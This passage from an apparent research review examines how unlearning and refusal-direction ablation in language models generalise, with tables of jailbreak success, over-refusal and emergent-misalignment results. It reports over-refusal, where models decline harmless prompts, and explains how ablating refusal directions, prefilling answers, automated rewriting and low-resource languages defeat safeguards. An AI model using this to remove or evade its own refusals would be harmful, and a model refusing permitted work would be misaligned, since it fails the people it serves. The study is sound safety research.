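In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, released in 2024 and later revised, Zhang and colleagues mainly argued that a model that unlearns instructions for theft may also lose instructions for making a bomb. They drew 100 training and 100 test questions at random from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing chat models. They paired each training question with a harmful answer to suppress and a written refusal, and used 1,000 ordinary conversations as the retain set. The training data contained no disguised requests.

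They call the NPO-based method Safe Unlearning. It also trains the model on the refusals and the ordinary conversations. Ordinary safety training uses the same refusals and conversations but does not penalise the harmful answers. They also tested RMU, circuit breaking, and mild and strong versions of preference training, which raises the probability of a refusal relative to that of the harmful answer.

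The table gives results for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. "Success" is the attack success rate of ten hand-written disguises on the 100 unseen questions, and perplexity is measured on harmful answers to the same questions. Over-refusal is measured on the separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Mistral: success | Mistral: perplexity | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: success | Llama: perplexity | Llama: over-refusal |
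|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.2% | 1.84 | 2.8% | 67.8% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Ordinary safety training | 27.3% | 1.96 | 5.6% | 54.3% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| Preference training, mild | 7.7% | 39.9 | 17.6% | 24.1% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| Preference training, strong | 0.4% | 16,700,000 | 24.4% | 0.2% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 4,580 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 7.4% | 21,500 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
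| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 763,000 | 7.2% | 0.8% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

On Mistral, the disguises succeeded 74.2% of the time before any defence, 27.3% after ordinary safety training and 1.7% after Safe Unlearning. The rate after Safe Unlearning was 1.5% on the questions used for training, so the protection extended almost completely to unseen questions. The perplexity of harmful answers to unseen questions rose from 1.84 to 763,000, although the model had never trained on those answers. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

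The judge that scored the answers is correct about 94.5% of the time, so a difference between rates of 1% and 2% means little. The undefended models had also been trained on the ordinary conversations, which may have weakened their safeguards and raised the starting rates. Neither effect is nearly enough to explain the fall from 74% to 2%.

### Clustered answers and shared phrases

Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons why suppressing one hundred answers affects a different hundred. One concerns where the answers lie in the model's hidden states. They took the unedited Llama's hidden states at the last layer and last token and plotted them in two dimensions. Plain harmful questions formed a cluster, and disguising them moved them into new clusters. Harmful answers, fed in without the questions, formed their own group, apart from harmless answers to harmless questions. On their account, unlearning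 some answers in this group causes the model to unlearn the rest too, whereas ordinary safety training acts on the questions and becomes less effective once a disguise has moved them.

The other reason is that harmful answers share wording. Training and test answers both contained stock openings such as "Here's a plan", and both recommended things like false identity papers. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of a word from one such recommendation in an answer to an unseen question fell from 0.153 to less than one in a million. However, words specific to unseen answers also became less likely. In one case, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.510 to 0.00004. The suppression also depended on context. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the opening word "Here" stayed at 0.93.

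The geometric evidence is much weaker than the behavioural evidence. The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close but distorts larger distances, so the gap between two clusters can't be used to measure how far apart their representations are. The plot also shows only the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues never correlate distance with change in behaviour, and because all harmful answers form one group, the plot can't be used to predict which of them will change most. Harmful and harmless answers also differ in subject and wording, and any of these differences, or harmfulness itself, could have produced the two groups.

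The paper's figures allow a partial check. If ordinary safety training works on the cluster of plain questions, it should help more with those than with disguised ones. The Llama results fit this prediction. Success on unseen questions fell by about a third for plain requests (25% to 17%) and by a fifth for hand-written disguises. On Mistral, however, success fell by half for plain requests (67% to 34%) and by almost two-thirds for hand-written disguises. Automatically generated disguises did resist ordinary training on Mistral, with one kind falling only from 87% to 84%. The account therefore holds for some disguises and not others, and we can't tell which from the plot.

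One could test this directly, with little compute, by measuring how far each of the 100 unseen answers is from its nearest training answer in the unedited model, then checking whether perplexity rose most for the closest answers. *RippleBench* grades its test topics by distance in this way, though for knowledge rather than refusals.

### Where transfer failed

Safe Unlearning was less effective against an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. On unseen questions, it reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 26% on Mistral and from 80% to 15% on Llama. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests, such as those for persuasive articles denying the scale of a historical atrocity. Zhang and colleagues asked for two answers to a request of this type and two answers to a request for building a weapon. The two weapon answers shared much of their material because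 there are a limited number of ways to build one, while the two articles used quite different arguments. Training on one harmful article therefore does little to stop the model from writing another.

They then tested the unlearned Llama on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark that sorts risks into 16 categories drawn from regulations and company policies. An automated attack succeeded most often in categories where the harm was often implicit (discrimination, child harm and hate speech) or often depended on context (privacy, sexual content, violent extremism and operational misuse). For example, a request to sort people's profiles by nationality is implicitly harmful, while a chemical sprayer might be for a garden or for an attack.

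These failures fit the view that a removal reaches only answers close to the training answers. They also fit two other explanations: the removal may reach only answers that share phrases with the training answers, or the model may have become more wary of requests that sound dangerous. Both would explain a failure on a request to sort profiles, which sounds harmless and can be answered without the stock phrases of a criminal plan. The distances that might distinguish these explanations are missing here too.

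### General caution as a rival explanation

A model that declines nearly a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, as Llama did after Safe Unlearning, will also decline many harmful prompts it never trained on, and closeness to the training answers need not be the reason. The table supports this suspicion, because the kinds of training that better protect unseen questions also tend to leave more over-refusal. Across the six kinds, the rank correlation between the two is 0.71 on Mistral and 0.89 on Llama, where 1 would mean identical orders, though these figures are rough with only six points per model. The two versions of preference training show the same pattern within one method. On Llama, the strong version cut the success of disguises from 24.1% to 0.2% and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 35.6%.

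But caution can't be the whole explanation. RMU on Mistral reduced the success rate of disguises from 74.2% to 14.6%, while over-refusal fell slightly. Circuit breaking on Llama reduced the success rate to 3.9% and barely raised over-refusal. When circuit breaking stops an attack, the model also often produces nonsense instead of a refusal, which is hard to explain as caution.

A narrower version of the same objection is that unlearning may only suppress opening phrases. A model that is less likely to begin with "Here's a plan" may never reach the harmful part, but could still write it once started. One class of attack tests this by supplying the first words of the answer. On unseen questions, it succeeded against the undefended models 92% of the time on Mistral and 87% on Llama. After ordinary safety training it still succeeded 85% and 88% of the time, and after Safe Unlearning it never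 succeeded. Safe Unlearning therefore also changed what the models write after the opening.

Over-refusal may occur because the representations of some harmless prompts are close to those of harmful ones. *X-Boundary* (2025) studied models defended by ordinary safety training or circuit breaking and found that they refused some harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. The hidden states of these queries, taken together with their responses, remained mixed with those of harmful queries. If closeness is the cause, a rise in over-refusal would be another, unwanted case of removal spreading to close prompts. The Llama results are compatible with this. After Safe Unlearning, the model refused many harmless prompts that sound dangerous but still answered nearly all the harmless questions on subjects closely related to the unlearned material.

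One could test the two explanations by comparing the harmless prompts that a model newly refuses with those it still answers. If the refused prompts' representations in the unedited model are closer to the forget set than those of the answered prompts, closeness explains the over-refusal. If the refused prompts lie at all distances, the model has become more cautious in general.

### Forecasting which refusals will disappear

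Mushtaq and colleagues made the prediction explicitly for refusal removal. They tested the Mistral model discussed earlier and a Qwen model, both with 7 billion parameters, and measured refusal rates in seven domains before and after each removal. The last row of the table gives refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Refusal rate on | Mistral: before | Mistral: cybersecurity removed | Mistral: safety removed | Qwen: before | Qwen: cybersecurity removed | Qwen: safety removed |
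|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| General safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
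| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0% | 44.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 47.0% | 10.5% |

To make the forecast, they took 200 prompts from each domain and recorded the unedited model's hidden states at each prompt's last token, at layer 5. They chose this layer because earlier work suggested that early-middle layers begin to determine whether a model refuses. After subtracting the average, they found the direction along which a domain's hidden states vary most and called it the concept vector. The forecast is the cosine between one domain's concept vector and the hidden states of prompts from another.

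On Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with every domain. Refusals fell in roughly the same pattern. Removing cybersecurity refusals lowered the refusal rate on general safety prompts by 30 points and on no other domain by more than about 6. Removing safety refusals lowered the rate on bias prompts from 96.5% to 39.5%, and it also fell sharply on cybersecurity, medical, legal and privacy prompts. Training the model directly on compliant answers, instead of unlearning its refusals, produced a similar pattern. This is the study's best evidence for the closeness view because it suggests that the pattern comes from the model rather than from one particular method.

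Toxicity prompts fit this view less well. The safety vector overlapped with them too, but their refusal rate on Mistral fell only from 100% to 96.5%. The model may have refused these prompts so firmly that a sizeable shift still left them on the refusing side of the boundary. If so, this is the problem from the previous section's worked example, where a distance doesn't show how near a prompt is to the boundary. The toxicity test set was also narrow, consisting of statements about women.

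When Mushtaq and colleagues removed safety refusals from Mistral, some other domains lost a larger share of their refusals than general safety, the target. General safety lost 61%, while cybersecurity lost 85%, privacy 66%, and medical and legal prompts 64%. Closeness alone would not predict this, because no prompts are closer to the target prompts than the target prompts themselves. Different margins could again explain the result, if the model had been refusing cybersecurity prompts only narrowly. But a forecast based on both each domain's margin and its distance is much less useful than one based on distance alone.

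Qwen fits the forecast less well. Removing its cybersecurity refusals lowered refusals by 10 points on sensitive content and by only 7 on general safety. Mushtaq and colleagues show the overlaps only for Mistral, so this result doesn't contradict a published forecast, but it doesn't support the view either. Removing safety refusals from Qwen also cut refusals of harmless prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%, a relative drop of 80%, almost the same as the 81% drop in the target domain. This looks like a general drop in caution, the opposite of the over-refusal on Llama. On Mistral, refusals of harmless prompts fell by only 18%, so a general drop explains much less there. The two models' safety results aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen needed more extensive training before it complied.

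Mushtaq and colleagues describe the match between overlap and lost refusals as a "notable correlation", but they give no coefficient, and two removals per model are very little evidence for one. The concept vector is also an odd choice, because the direction along which cybersecurity prompts differ most from one another may reflect their length or format. It may have nothing to do with what distinguishes them from other prompts or why the model refuses them.

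A further experiment suggests that overlap determines how far removal spreads by default, but that training can change this. Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the safety removal with a retain set that included refusals from the other domains. On Mistral, the cybersecurity refusal rate rose from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above its original level, while the safety refusal rate stayed low at 40.9%. The rate for bias, which also overlapped with safety, rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%.

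### Overlapping features

Some researchers have tried to explain why closeness should matter at all. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from the observation that a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have coordinates. It can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap. Write a hidden state as a sum of features,

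$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, of length one, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. Suppose training strengthens a target feature $t$ by adding $\alpha\,d_t$ to the hidden state. Every other feature $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta f_j\approx\alpha\,(d_j\cdot d_t)=\alpha\cos(d_j,d_t).$$

A feature orthogonal to the target does not change, and one whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.2 changes a fifth as much as the target. When $\alpha$ is negative, the same formula describes removal, which would weaken both the target and the features close to it.

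Minegishi and colleagues tested only the strengthening case. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. In all five models, features of insecure code were closer to features of toxic language than features of secure code were. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, the average cosine similarity to toxic-language features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code.

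Within the Gemma family, models with higher cosines also gave more misaligned answers. The 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had cosines of 0.209, 0.173 and 0.139 and gave 97, 63 and 6 misaligned answers, respectively. This pattern does not hold across families. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest cosine, 0.303, but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a cosine of 0.168 and gave 81. The rank correlation over all five models is only 0.3.

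They then tried to prevent the damage by removing the half of the training examples closest to toxic features. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 when they removed half at random. When a language model read the examples and removed the toxic-looking ones instead, the number fell to 59, so in this setting hidden states added very little to what a reader could see in the text.

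The derivation also explains only how strengthening one feature of a hidden state strengthens others in the same hidden state. For the effect to spread to other prompts, training must add roughly the same vector to their hidden states too, and the formula doesn't establish that it will. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, and that they never moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether behaviour changed.

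### An experiment that varies the overlap

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran roughly this kind of experiment on knowledge removal in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the English Wikipedia. The models differed only in how far training separated biology from everything else. In each layer, they reserved a small group of parameters for biology. During the separating phase, biology articles could change only those parameters, and the model was regularly trained on other articles with those parameters switched off. This phase ranged from none of the training to all of it across the six models. By three measures of distance between sets of hidden states, biology was farther from the other subjects in models with a longer separating phase.

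They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods and compared the damage to other knowledge at an equal level of forgetting. With RMU and a variant of gradient ascent, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage as the least separated one. With the third method, which pushes the parameters away from their original values, the damage differed by a factor of only 1.3, within the margin of error. Neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry were damaged more than distant ones, as the closeness view implies. For two of the three methods, the damage to these neighbouring subjects was also smaller in the more separated models.

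This is the strongest causal support for the view in language models, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same throughout. However, Wybitul and colleagues note that their training may change other properties of a model besides entanglement. It also concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved parameters, and this, rather than the distances between hidden states, might be why unlearning does less damage. The experiment also concerns whole fields of knowledge in very small models, and nobody has repeated it with refusals.

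### A lower bound for image generators

The most ambitious argument concerns a different kind of model. Diffusion models produce a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, ask what must happen to pictures of donkeys when such a model unlearns horses. Their answer rests on the overlap coefficient

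$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{vol}(R_{\text{target}}\cap R_{\text{others}})}{\operatorname{vol}(R_{\text{target}})},$$

where $R_{\text{target}}$ is the region that the target concept occupies in the space of hidden states, slightly enlarged, and $R_{\text{others}}$ is the region of all other concepts. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that other concepts cover the target's region completely.

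The argument has three steps. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces a horse, and after a successful edit it does so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If that probability can change by at most $L$ for each unit that the hidden state moves, the state must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Call the smallest such movement $\Delta$. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the overlap must move by at least $\Delta$ too. If they make up at least a share $\kappa$ of all non-target prompts, the average movement over those prompts satisfies

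$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(p)-h_{\text{old}}(p)\|_2\;\ge\;\kappa\,\Delta\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Perfect removal without any movement of other concepts would then be impossible whenever there is overlap, regardless of the method.

The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Removal succeeds only if the prompts that produce horses move. Wang and colleagues assume that every prompt in the region moves, including any donkey prompt that lands there, which is what the closeness view is meant to establish. The assumption about shares is also strong. If the region for "puppy" completely covers the region for "dog", then $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound implies that the average non-target prompt moves by $\Delta$, even if most of those prompts ask for aeroplanes and violins. The theorem also bounds movement rather than damage, and a hidden state can move a long way without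 making the donkey it produces any worse.

The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. After one method was used to unlearn horses, hidden states had moved by an average of 15.82 for horse prompts, 8.82 for neighbours such as ponies and donkeys, and 3.10 for castles and cars. Wang and colleagues also estimated $\kappa$ in the unedited model and compared it with the later damage, a comparison that the work on harmful answers lacks. The table shows the results for STEREO, an aggressive unlearning method. "Neighbours preserved" is how often the model still draws neighbouring concepts recognisably, relative to the original model.

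| Target | Overlap $\kappa$ | Movement of neighbours | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8% |

Fewer neighbours always survived when the overlap was greater, but the amounts don't correspond well. The neighbours of cats moved three times as far as those of castles but survived almost as often. They moved as far as the neighbours of horses but survived at a very different rate. With five more targets and four methods, average preservation again fell steadily, but only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate of $\kappa$ also depends on when it is measured. For castles it is 0.27 halfway through denoising and 0.77 at step 10 of 50, although the ranking of the targets changes little.

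Wang and colleagues targeted only ordinary objects, not harmful content. Even for objects, how much removal spread to neighbours depended heavily on the method. STEREO removed every castle and preserved 32% of the neighbours, whereas a method that adjusts only the text input while the model runs removed 98% of castles and preserved 98% of the neighbours.

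## The view that refusals share one mechanism, whatever the distance between prompts

A model may refuse for many reasons but produce every refusal through the same mechanism. If all refusals depend on one shared component of the hidden state, removing that component affects distant prompts as much as near ones. The distance between two prompts then poorly predicts whether removing refusal on one will also remove it on the other.

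In the simplest version, the model refuses a prompt $p$ whenever

$$s(p)=\hat r\cdot h(p)>\tau,$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, $h(p)$ is the prompt's hidden state and $\tau$ is a positive threshold. Ablating $\hat r$ sets $s(p)$ to zero for every prompt, so all refusals end, and the distances between prompts never enter the argument. In the earlier worked example, prompts $A=(4,1)$ and $D=(4,9)$ are 8 units apart, but removing the first coordinate ends both refusals.

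An edit may also lower $s(p)$ by a fixed amount instead of erasing it. The model then first stops refusing prompts whose $s(p)$ was only just above $\tau$, again wherever those prompts lie. This may have happened to the cybersecurity refusals in the experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues.

Arditi and colleagues started this line of work in 2024. They computed the direction they erased from harmful and ordinary instructions, and adding it instead made the models refuse harmless requests. They worked in English and treated harmful requests as a single class, so they couldn't show how far the mechanism extends across languages or types of harmful request. Later studies compute the direction from one group of prompts and test it on another.

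Even a perfect ablation result would be limited evidence about unlearning, because ablation acts on every prompt, while a model can learn in training to treat prompts differently. Mistral did so when Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from other domains to the retain set.

### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English prompts from Arditi and colleagues into 13 other languages. Before any edit, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 0.4% of 572 harmful prompts in English and at most 7.9% in every other language except Yoruba, where it answered 56.6%. The researchers then computed separate refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in three models. The models answered around 90% or more of the harmful prompts in nearly every language, whichever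 direction was removed. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's rate in Yoruba from 57% to 87%.

Their explanation is that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel. They also measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate in each language, using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score was highest in English, which might explain why models refuse most reliably there. But in the other languages, a higher score doesn't reliably go with more refusals. On Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), even though the model answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

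A request translated from English keeps its meaning and, until the late layers, much the same hidden states, so it stays close to the original despite the change of language. The closeness view therefore also predicts that ablation will spread across languages, and we can't use that spread to decide between the two views.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three languages for which models have little training text. She used one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model answered.

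| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high numbers for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are misleading, because the model already answered most of them. To correct for this, Ivanova calculates how much of the possible increase occurred:

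$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the share answered. The English direction achieves 0.81 of the possible increase on Bashkir prompts, but the Bashkir direction achieves only 0.01 on English ones. A cosine between the two directions is the same either way round, so it can't predict this difference.

Ivanova's own figures show partial transfer from Tajik, contrary to her conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusals in any language. The Tajik direction raised the answer rate from 24.7% to 71.9% on Belarusian prompts ($\Delta = 0.63$) and from 4.9% to 33.2% on English prompts ($\Delta = 0.30$).

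The directions are probably weak because of how researchers find them. If the model answers nearly all the harmful prompts, as it does the harmless ones, the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets reflects subject matter much more than refusal. The English direction still removed most of the few refusals left in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanism in those languages but rarely triggers it. The evidence comes from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations through related languages and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

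### One direction in different architectures

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. State-space models, such as Falcon-Mamba, instead keep a running summary that they update at each token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether state-space models represent refusal the same way transformers do.

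The coordinates of two separately trained models don't correspond, so the researchers first had to align them. They gave both models the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's. With one row per prompt in $X$ and $Y$, this rotation is

$$R=\underset{R^{\top}R=I}{\arg\min}\;\|XR-Y\|_F .$$

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles. A more flexible map could stretch the space to map almost any direction in one model onto the refusal direction of the other. Success with a rotation is therefore stronger evidence that the two models arrange prompts similarly.

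They then took the refusal direction from a transformer, rotated it into another model and removed it there. As a control, they did the same with a random direction, after removing its component along the second model's own refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates. RWKV-6 is another model without attention, and Zamba2 mixes attention with Mamba-type layers.

| Edited model | Source of direction | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
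|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba-type parts | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention parts | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result for Falcon-Mamba is convincing. Removing its own refusal direction jailbreaks the model 41.5% of the time, about the same as removing the imported one, while removing a random direction has no effect. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker, even though the apparent effect is larger, because removing a random direction jailbreaks that model nearly a third of the time. Over half of the apparent effect is therefore not specific to refusal.

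Bosco and Srinivasan also moved a harm detector, a simple classifier of hidden states, from one model to the other. When they left out the hardest category of prompts while fitting it, the transferred detector scored 0.75 on that category, compared with 0.78 for the target model's own detector, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the transferred detector's score fell to 0.33.

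A rotation is a slightly less strict test than it sounds. The researchers fitted it to the same harmful and harmless prompts in both models, so it will tend to line up the two harmful groups and the two harmless groups. Any two models that clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts would therefore pass part of the test. The test would be harder to pass if the mismatched pairs always joined one harmful prompt to another, because the groups would still line up and only the finer arrangement would be wrong.

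Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable direction from what a single layer adds to the hidden state, but amplifying a direction computed from the hidden state itself mostly broke the text. Where they applied the direction made no clear difference. Most distances in this literature are computed from the hidden state itself, so they may include much that is unrelated to refusals.

These experiments show that separately trained models can share a refusal direction. They don't test whether one model uses that direction for all its refusals, because they again put all the harmful prompts in a single class.

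### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this view on 11 sets of prompts. Seven are about safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests that need abilities the model lacks, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. The researchers computed a direction for each set in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

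In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though they ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for the four other kinds. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. The cosines between kinds are, if anything, too high, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of prompts from one shared harmless pool. This gives them something in common whatever the model does when it refuses.

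Subject matter is another possible explanation, since hate speech and tax advice are different topics. The researchers found that every kind of refusal covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject and recomputed the directions. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. This suggests that the directions reflect the reason for refusing at least in part, but the evidence is thin because the other five rewrites had little or no effect.

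#### Amplifying the directions

The researchers tested each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. Amplifying any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in the other models. The direction for incomplete requests was the exception, leaving Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%, close to the original 50%.

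This similarity is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because all directions appear equally effective once a model refuses nearly everything. At a medium strength, Gemma refused at least 94% of harmful prompts with every direction, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the direction. The safety directions made it refuse nearly everything at lower strengths than the others did.

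The directions also changed the wording of refusals, which a count of refusals does not measure. When the direction for requests that treat the model as a person was amplified, Gemma said in every refusal that it lacked some ability. With the general safety direction, it cited harm or ethics in every refusal.

#### Removing the directions

Ablation gave very different results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts, across all 11 kinds, that each model stopped refusing. The researchers built some directions from one kind of prompt and others from a mixture, and drew the prompts for each mixture at random five times.

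| Direction ablated | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 single kinds, lowest to highest | 0.9–91.8% | 14.1–39.8% | 0–14.1% |
| General safety, as one of the 11 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| General safety, from a curated selection | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Mixture of all 11, average draw | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered mixture, average draw | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Filtered mixture, best draw | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

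Single-kind directions mostly transferred poorly, and in Gemma none of them worked well. A direction built from a plain mixture of all 11 kinds averaged only 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8%. The paper's main results table instead lists 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for a direction built from all 11 kinds, and the gap between these figures and the single-kind results is presented as evidence of a shared core. The appendices show that the table's figures are mislabeled. The 87.1% for Qwen belongs to the curated safety direction, which uses prompts from a single dataset, and the other two are the best draws of the filtered mixture.

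The correction changes the argument. A direction doesn't need to come from many kinds of prompt to affect many kinds of refusal. The two general safety directions came from the same dataset, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts each, yet in Gemma one ended 1.8% of refusals and the other 75.8%. The single-kind directions may therefore do poorly because they are bad estimates of a shared direction, rather than because each kind of refusal has its own mechanism. Results also varied widely between random draws, from 16.8% to 63.8% across five draws of the plain mixture on Qwen.

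The same correction helps explain an apparent contradiction about safety. The paper's text reports that ablating a safety direction ended nearly all refusals of hate speech and crime prompts, but the main table shows almost no effect for the general safety direction. The appendices show that these results come from different test prompts and, evidently, different directions. The text doesn't identify the stronger direction, but it is probably the curated one, since the single-kind version was too weak to produce that result.

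Distance still matters in these results. Ablating the curated safety direction in Gemma ended 95.7% of the refusals in the safety and content-policy group but only 25.0% in the group about missing abilities and unclear requests, the graded pattern that the closeness view predicts. In Qwen, however, the figures were 92.4% and 75.7%, much closer to what a single mechanism would produce. The Llama figures of 64.5% and 53.3% are harder to interpret because the test used prompts that Qwen had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them before any edit.

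The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of answers where the humans agreed with one another. When the humans were divided, it often labelled a clarifying question as a refusal. Such answers are especially common for incomplete requests, so the figures for the second group are less reliable.

Nobody has compared the cosines between directions with the results of ablation pair by pair, and one result suggests they may not match. In Gemma, the direction from an over-refusal benchmark had cosines of at most 0.24 with the directions for the four non-safety kinds of refusal, yet ablating it in Qwen ended 81.1% of refusals of those kinds. The paper doesn't report the cosines for Qwen, which might be higher.

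#### A shared core and a specialised remainder

The researchers examined sparse autoencoder features to explain how different directions can have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 for each kind. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, whereas almost none would if the lists were independent.

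Outside this core, some features appeared in only one or a few lists and matched a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers or curt replies saying the model didn't understand. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of mostly the same features. Amplifying any direction activates the shared core, which makes the model refuse, while the other features affect the reasons it gives. The researchers supported this by amplifying only the ten highest-ranked features of each kind, which again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying random features had much weaker effects.

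The size of the core is less certain than its existence. Ten features were enough to change behaviour, so a list of 1,000 is very long, and features near the bottom may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The shared harmless pool also makes overlap more likely, because a feature that is rarely active on that pool can rank highly in every list. The feature names also call for some caution, since a language model labelled the same feature as concerning harmful public communications when given one set of examples and unsupported media requests when given another.

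### Several independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reject the idea of a single direction more firmly. They used an optimiser, rather than averages over prompts, to search for directions that changed refusals in the expected way when added or removed, with little effect on answers to harmless prompts.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, all at right angles to one another, contains every direction of the form

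$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

except zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became much less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

Right angles might seem to show that two directions belong to separate mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal and have length one, ablating $v$ leaves the component of the hidden state along $r$ unchanged:

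$$r^{\top}(x-vv^{\top}x)=r^{\top}x .$$

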